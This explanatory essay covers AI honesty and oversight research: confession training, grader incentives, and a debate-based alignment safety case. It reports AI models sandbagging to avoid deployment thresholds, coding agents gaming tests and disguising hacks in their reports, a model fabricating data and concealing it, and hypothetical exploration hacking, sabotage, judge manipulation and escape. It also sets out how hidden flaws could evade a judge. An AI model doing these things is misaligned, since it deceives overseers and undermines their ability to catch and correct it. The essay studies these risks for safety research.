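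In January 2026, Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. When the model had misbehaved, the trained version was more likely to say it had failed a particular instruction and less likely to say it wasn't sure. Training changed little when the model had behaved well. Since the original failures were mostly honest confusion, part of the gain may have come from the model being more thorough rather than less inclined to lie.

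Both companies train the same network to do the work and to report on it. *Split Personality Training* (2026), which proposes a rival method, warns that honesty training could therefore degrade the model's ordinary performance. Its method trains a separate set of added weights to do the honest reporting and keeps them switched off while the model writes its main answer.

### Admitting only what the grader would notice

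The reward goes to admissions that the grader judges accurate, whether or not they are. A model may therefore learn to admit only the faults that the grader would have found anyway.

Suppose the prover has found a fatal flaw in its proof. Under DeepSeek's formula, if the verifier also finds the flaw, admitting it earns 0.24 and hiding it earns nothing. If the verifier misses the flaw and gives the proof a 1, hiding it earns the full reward of 1, while admitting it earns only 0.76 because the prover's score then disagrees with the verifier's. Admitting the flaw gains 0.24 in the first case and loses 0.24 in the second, so it raises the expected reward only if the verifier has a better than even chance of finding the flaw. The formula therefore discourages admitting flaws that would probably be missed, even though those admissions would give the verifier new information.

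Letting the verifier read the self-critique before scoring the proof would fix this but create a worse problem. An admission could then lower the proof's score from 1 to 0, and the prover would lose 0.76 points and gain only 0.24 in return. OpenAI's separation avoids both problems because the judge can use the confession to find the fault without reducing the answer's reward.

Separation doesn't remove the incentive to hide things that are hard to explain. Suppose a model has subtly tampered with a measurement. The judge has a 1% chance of noticing this without help, and a 5% chance of misunderstanding a full confession and marking it as inaccurate. Denial then succeeds 99% of the time and confession 95% of the time. The model would do better to report a few trivial shortcomings and leave out the tampering.

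Barak and colleagues reply that a truthful account is usually easier to produce than a convincing lie, and that serious, deliberate misconduct should be the easiest kind to prove. The judge also doesn't need the correct answers, so developers can use confession training on all their ordinary training tasks, not just special tests of honesty. These arguments are good for blatant cheating but weaker for misconduct that looks like a reasonable judgement call, where the model may have no simple evidence to show and a denial needs no elaborate story. Barak and colleagues acknowledge the related limit that a model may give answers to the questions developers ask but "not to questions we did not know to ask for".

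Their own follow-up contains a possible example. In one test, the model learned that its developers wouldn't deploy it if it scored above 50%, and it sometimes gave wrong answers on purpose. Training made the confessions in this test worse. In most of the failures, the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say it did so to avoid crossing the threshold. Barak and colleagues consider these borderline cases. Still, the objection predicts this pattern, because a judge can confirm a wrong answer much more easily than a motive.

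Models already sometimes think about what a grader will see. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) examined 467 episodes in which AI coding agents cheated. In 97% of them, the agent recognised in its reasoning that the test conflicted with the specification, and in 35% it considered whether a grader, reviewer or auditor would notice. Many agents mentioned in their reports the special case they had added but gave it a neutral name, such as a "calibration expectation". A judge who doesn't know what to look for could easily accept such a report as complete.

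Asking a model directly can help expose its errors. The Irish Times' *‘You do not answer to corporations or governments’* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed six incidents of misbehaviour by its models in September 2026. A Chinese news article on the disclosure, 李's *当AI开始"撒谎"，OpenAI披露旗舰模型六起"异常行为"*, describes a model that couldn't find the data it needed, invented plausible historical values, and concealed this until someone explicitly asked. With confession requests, the model is asked every time, but in general terms, which may not be specific enough to draw out a fault that nobody suspects.

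An opponent could make the question more specific. In the tampering example, suppose a critic reads the confession and has a 10% chance of exposing what it leaves out. Denial would then succeed only 89% of the time, so confessing, which succeeds 95% of the time, would be the better choice. The critic would need a reward too, but if it were rewarded for every alleged omission the judge believed, it would have the same incentive as DeepMind's critics to accuse models that had nothing to confess.

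## From winning debates to trusting the model: a proposed safety case

Rewards for attacks or admissions shape a model during training, but the developer must then decide whether to deploy it. A good training score isn't enough to justify deployment, because the model may have learned to please the judge or may behave differently after training. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), written by four researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, sets out what a developer would have to show.

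In a safety case, a developer argues step by step, with evidence for each step, that using a system in a particular setting won't cause unacceptable harm. Google DeepMind has committed to producing safety cases for future models above certain capability thresholds, and Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to similar documents. Earlier sketches mostly argued that a model was unable to do serious harm, or that safeguards would stop it. Buhl and colleagues address the harder case of a system that could do egregious harm but won't. They call their argument a sketch because much of the evidence doesn't exist yet, and they say the argument isn't strong with current techniques.

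### An AI researcher that might sabotage its work

In the safety case's example, an AI company uses a slightly superhuman agent for its own AI research. Staff send it questions that would have taken a person 5 to 15 days to answer in 2025. The agent works for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, in a data centre with no outside connection, and sends back something like a research paper. Staff then reset the data centre. A second copy of the model, which would need a separate safety case, gives researchers advice but can't run code.

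The agent could escape, hide malicious code in its output, or sabotage the research. Buhl and colleagues consider only sabotage, which includes faking data, running misleading experiments and putting false claims in a paper.

Agents that do this kind of work now exist. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 devise training methods against ten known problems, such as deception and sycophancy. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Success was measured on public benchmarks, which makes this research comparatively safe to automate, but debate is meant for research that no benchmark can score.

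Sabotage may also be hard to tell from ordinary failure. Mowshowitz reported in *AI #194* (November 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. Weak results alone aren't sabotage, but a company relying on such a model would need to know the cause.

### The four claims

1. **Training has taught the model to play the debate game well.** The developer would need a proof that good players with realistic computing power exist, signs that further training brings little improvement, and evidence that the model isn't avoiding better strategies.
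2. **A model that plays well is wrong in at most a small share of cases, ε′.** This needs a proof about the rules of the game, and experiments showing that judges are reliable on the small questions they have to decide.
3. **The error rate stays below a slightly higher limit, ε, after deployment.** The developer would continue training and show that updates come often enough and reach every copy of the model.
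4. **An error rate of ε is too low to cause unacceptable harm.** Experts would estimate how many bad actions sabotage requires, and the developer would calculate how likely the agent is to manage that many.

Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers, so a sincere mistake counts against the model but a misleading choice of true statements does not.

### Why good play should produce correct answers

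The second claim needs a game with an honest equilibrium, where neither debater could score higher by answering dishonestly. Debaters with limited computing power must also be able to play it. Buhl and colleagues were thinking of prover–estimator debate, where a debater can say that an argument contains an error without finding it, but their reasoning could apply to other debate rules.

Debate is for questions whose answers are too hard to check, so a developer can't compare the equilibrium answers with the truth. Buhl and colleagues instead compare debate with an imaginary process they call M, which writes out every possible argument and counterargument and asks a simulated human judge about every branch. If there are twenty possible arguments at each of five levels, M needs 20⁵ judgements, or 3.2 million, while a debate follows one branch and needs only one. The developer has to show that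 a well-played debate gives nearly the same answer as M, and that M's answer is usually true.

The first part has to be proved mathematically. The main danger is obfuscated arguments, because two debaters might miss a flaw that M would find by expanding everything. The later theorem on prover–estimator debate supplies much of this proof, but only for arguments that small errors can't overturn.

The truth of M's answers is harder to establish. Some true conclusions may have no step-by-step argument for them. A researcher who has seen many projects fail may correctly judge that the next one will too, without being able to prove it. Buhl and colleagues think this could be common in AI research. That limits what debate can be used for, but a false conclusion with a convincing argument is more dangerous. A debater might use a word in one sense in one subclaim and in another elsewhere, as in OpenAI's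 iceberg debate. A judge who sees only one subclaim can't notice the switch. Cross-examination was designed to catch this, but prover–estimator debate has no equivalent rule.

M also depends on judges without predictable biases that a debater could learn to exploit. The developer therefore has to show that people are reliable enough and that the model simulating them is faithful enough. Trial debates in mathematics can test people against known answers, though the results may not carry over to other subjects. The model's faithfulness needs testing too. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, debates that made people more accurate made a small AI judge much less accurate. Nobody had trained that judge to imitate people, but the result is a good reason not to assume that a model will respond to arguments as people do.

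Elasky and colleagues recommend a similar audit of both the critic and the judge before developers use debate to produce rewards for a new kind of task.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* points out that a debater can choose which true statements to make, and that even a correct verdict doesn't determine everything this choice may convey.

### Whether training reaches honest play

Even if the rules reward honesty perfectly, training could still produce a bad debater. Training may settle in a local equilibrium, where neither debater gains from a small change in strategy, although a large change would help. A flat training curve doesn't rule this out. In Google DeepMind's mathematics experiments, accuracy levelled off below what training on the correct answers achieved, and Kenton and colleagues have no detailed explanation for this.

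Theory offers only weak reassurance. If a game is small enough to list every strategy in a table, a computer can find a Stackelberg equilibrium in time proportional to the table's size, but nobody could write such a table for debates in ordinary language. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that it is therefore quite uncertain whether standard training methods would find the right equilibrium in a realistic time.

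In the proposed safety case, the main suspected obstacle is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy so that training can't reinforce it. For example, a debater might know a good counterargument but never use it, to keep people from learning about it. To the judge, this looks the same as having no counterargument.

The safety case therefore requires an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the model isn't passing up substantial rewards. This is a more precise target than detecting "scheming", because the developer needs only to ask whether a much better score was available. Buhl and colleagues suggest several ways to find out:

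- Sample many attempts from a trusted model and keep the best. Its score gives a rough minimum for what the stronger model should achieve.
- Train a separate model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring.
- Keep one debater, Alice, fixed and train her opponent, Bob, further. If her reward barely falls, she probably wasn't holding back.
- Examine the model's weights for signs that some additional training data would have an unusually large effect on its reward.

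None of these is reliable yet. For instance, Bob could also be holding back in the third test. Buhl and colleagues call exploration hacking a major gap and expect that closing it will take new methods for looking inside models.

An exploration guarantee also depends on the scoring rule. In a win-or-lose debate, a critic who keeps quiet about a flaw gives up a chance of winning, so the silence should show up as lost reward. Under Demski's rule, a critic who expects a convincing false rebuttal earns more by conceding. The critic could then pass every test of exploration while hiding the flaw, because hiding it is the strategy that earns the most reward. The developer has to decide how to score objections and concessions before an exploration guarantee is much use.

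A commenter on the forum version of *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* argued that a universal guarantee would be almost as hard to get as alignment itself. If an AI knows a password that people could check but never guess, no realistic amount of trial and error would get the AI to reveal it. A method that always elicited such knowledge would amount to building an AI that reliably tries to tell people whatever they can verify, which is most of the alignment problem. The commenter also expected debaters to keep improving with more training, which leaves no obvious point at which to conclude that they are playing the game well.

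This objection is strong against a guarantee covering every possible secret, but weaker against the limited system in the example. The same commenter thought that handling particular cases at limited levels of capability was very doable. Kenton and colleagues start from the more modest assumption that the models aren't misaligned enough to collude when debate training begins, and hope that training will keep them that way. They warn that if the models are already misaligned, the debaters could easily cooperate to fool the judge.

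### Why some errors are acceptable

After deployment, the agent may meet unfamiliar questions, or may have behaved well only because it was in training, so the developer keeps training it. Every answer and action still goes to debate, on questions such as whether an action was the right next step, and the developer updates the model every k steps. The final paper is checked more thoroughly. A version of the model trained for this purpose debates it n times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every time.

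Some errors will still get through. Buhl and colleagues make the worst-case assumption that each one is a deliberate move by a competent adversary. They then argue that successful sabotage would take many such moves, more than the agent could make before staff reset the data centre.

That argument requires a limit on errors within each run, not just a low average error rate. Suppose a run consists of 1,000 actions, 1% of actions are bad on average, and sabotage takes 20 bad actions. If errors occur independently, a run has about a 0.3% chance of containing 20 or more. But an agent that behaves perfectly in half its runs and takes 20 bad actions in each of the others has the same 1% error rate, and its sabotage succeeds in half its runs. Resetting the data centre doesn't prevent this, because each copy can choose at random whether to sabotage its run, without contacting the others. Buhl and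 colleagues mention the related possibility that separate copies could coordinate without communicating because they are the same system.

They also give a formula for the total loss compared with a perfectly aligned system. Leaving out a constant factor, it is at most

ρk√T + ρε′T

where ρ is the most damage a single decision can do, k is the delay between updates and T is the total number of decisions. The first term is the cost of adapting to new situations, and the second comes from errors that debate doesn't catch. With ρ = 1, k = 100 and ε′ = 1%, the first term is 100,000 after a million decisions and the second is 10,000. After 100 million decisions both are a million, and from then on the uncaught errors dominate. Continued training keeps the agent from getting worse, but it can't remove mistakes that the judge never recognises.

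If a single decision could be catastrophic, ρ is as large as everything at stake, and the formula offers no protection. Retraining afterwards would be too late, and an agent only pretending to be aligned could wait for one good opportunity to cause harm. Buhl and colleagues therefore limit the safety case to settings where a few errors cannot do great damage. They have early ideas for extending it, such as debating many candidate actions before the agent carries one out, but are far from confident that these would work.

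They also exclude questions that involve value judgements, where they expect people's systematic errors to be worse. That still leaves plenty of research to automate, but it probably excludes some of the decisions a company would most want help with, such as whether to release its next model.

### A contest of truths or of manipulation

Another commenter on the forum version doubted that two superhuman debaters would convey subtle truths to the judge, and expected a "manipulation tug-of-war on the judge" instead. The commenter also thought that the debaters, perhaps together with the simulated judge, would persuade people to let them out. Both doubts were based on the belief that AI would progress quickly from being competent enough to help to being radically beyond human ability.

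A member of the team replied that they too were "pretty unsure" and wanted to see what better debaters would do. They were hopeful mainly because debate can focus on one claim at a time. In an ordinary debate, a speaker can hide a manipulative argument among many others, but a debater who has to defend whichever claim is challenged can lose the whole debate over that one argument. The team member also conceded that the fourth claim was the weakest part of the case, because the agent might talk staff out of the restrictions or tamper with its own continued training. The team thought there would still be a useful period when other safeguards could contain such problems while debate caught subtler sabotage.

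The 2026 training results partly support both sides. Critics learned to manipulate the judge, as the sceptic expected, but the proposers still became more accurate. The experiments didn't test the team's reason for hope, because the critics attacked whole solutions and nobody narrowed the dispute to a single claim. The models were also far from superhuman at the task.

Wei Dai, who has written about how people make progress in philosophy, worried that debaters might lead a judge to questions unlike any the judge had considered before, by accident or as a kind of "jailbreak" for people. The judge might then answer in confusion or need a very long time to think. People also accept bad philosophical arguments and are hard to talk out of them, so Dai doubted that human judgement would withstand much pressure from an AI system trying to win.

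Geoffrey Irving, one of the four researchers, broadly agreed with the concern but was more optimistic. He hoped for protocols that report uncertainty when a debate strays too far from questions people usually answer well. He compared imperfect theories to Newtonian physics, which is wrong in extreme conditions but works across a wide range. Dai answered that an AI limited to Newtonian answers could fail disastrously, especially against adversaries, and that nobody can say exactly where our philosophical theories stop working. Irving replied that people knew how far they had tested Newton's theory long before they had a better one. An AI could therefore argue that a question lies outside the tested range, even if people couldn't follow the theory that answers it. He accepted that this would limit what people could learn from the AI, and that the limit would be fatal if success required the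 better theory.

Irving's answer depends on rewarding one kind of concession, the justified admission that a debate can't settle the question. He and his co-authors already wanted judges to do this in 2018. Rewarding these admissions would help only if developers were willing to leave those questions unanswered, which could put them at a disadvantage against competitors.

### Present use by developers

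As of early December 2026, no developer appears to have said publicly that it uses debate to train or oversee a model outside research. Google DeepMind's published training runs were research on competition mathematics. Kenton and colleagues expect companies to use current models to judge the training of the next generation, while people design the rules and audit the results. They want debate to make those judgements more accurate, but they present this as a forecast, not a description of how Google trains Gemini.

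Rohin Shah, who argued against Demski's scoring rule, co-wrote *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* about DeepMind's AGI safety and alignment team. Shah and Farquhar (2026) write that the team has come to "focus more on landing things in production". They are describing the team's work in general, so the remark isn't evidence that debate is in production.

DeepSeek's proof-writing model is probably the finished system closest to debate, although its training didn't set models against each other. Companies disclose little about how they train their leading models, so a company could be using debate without having said so.
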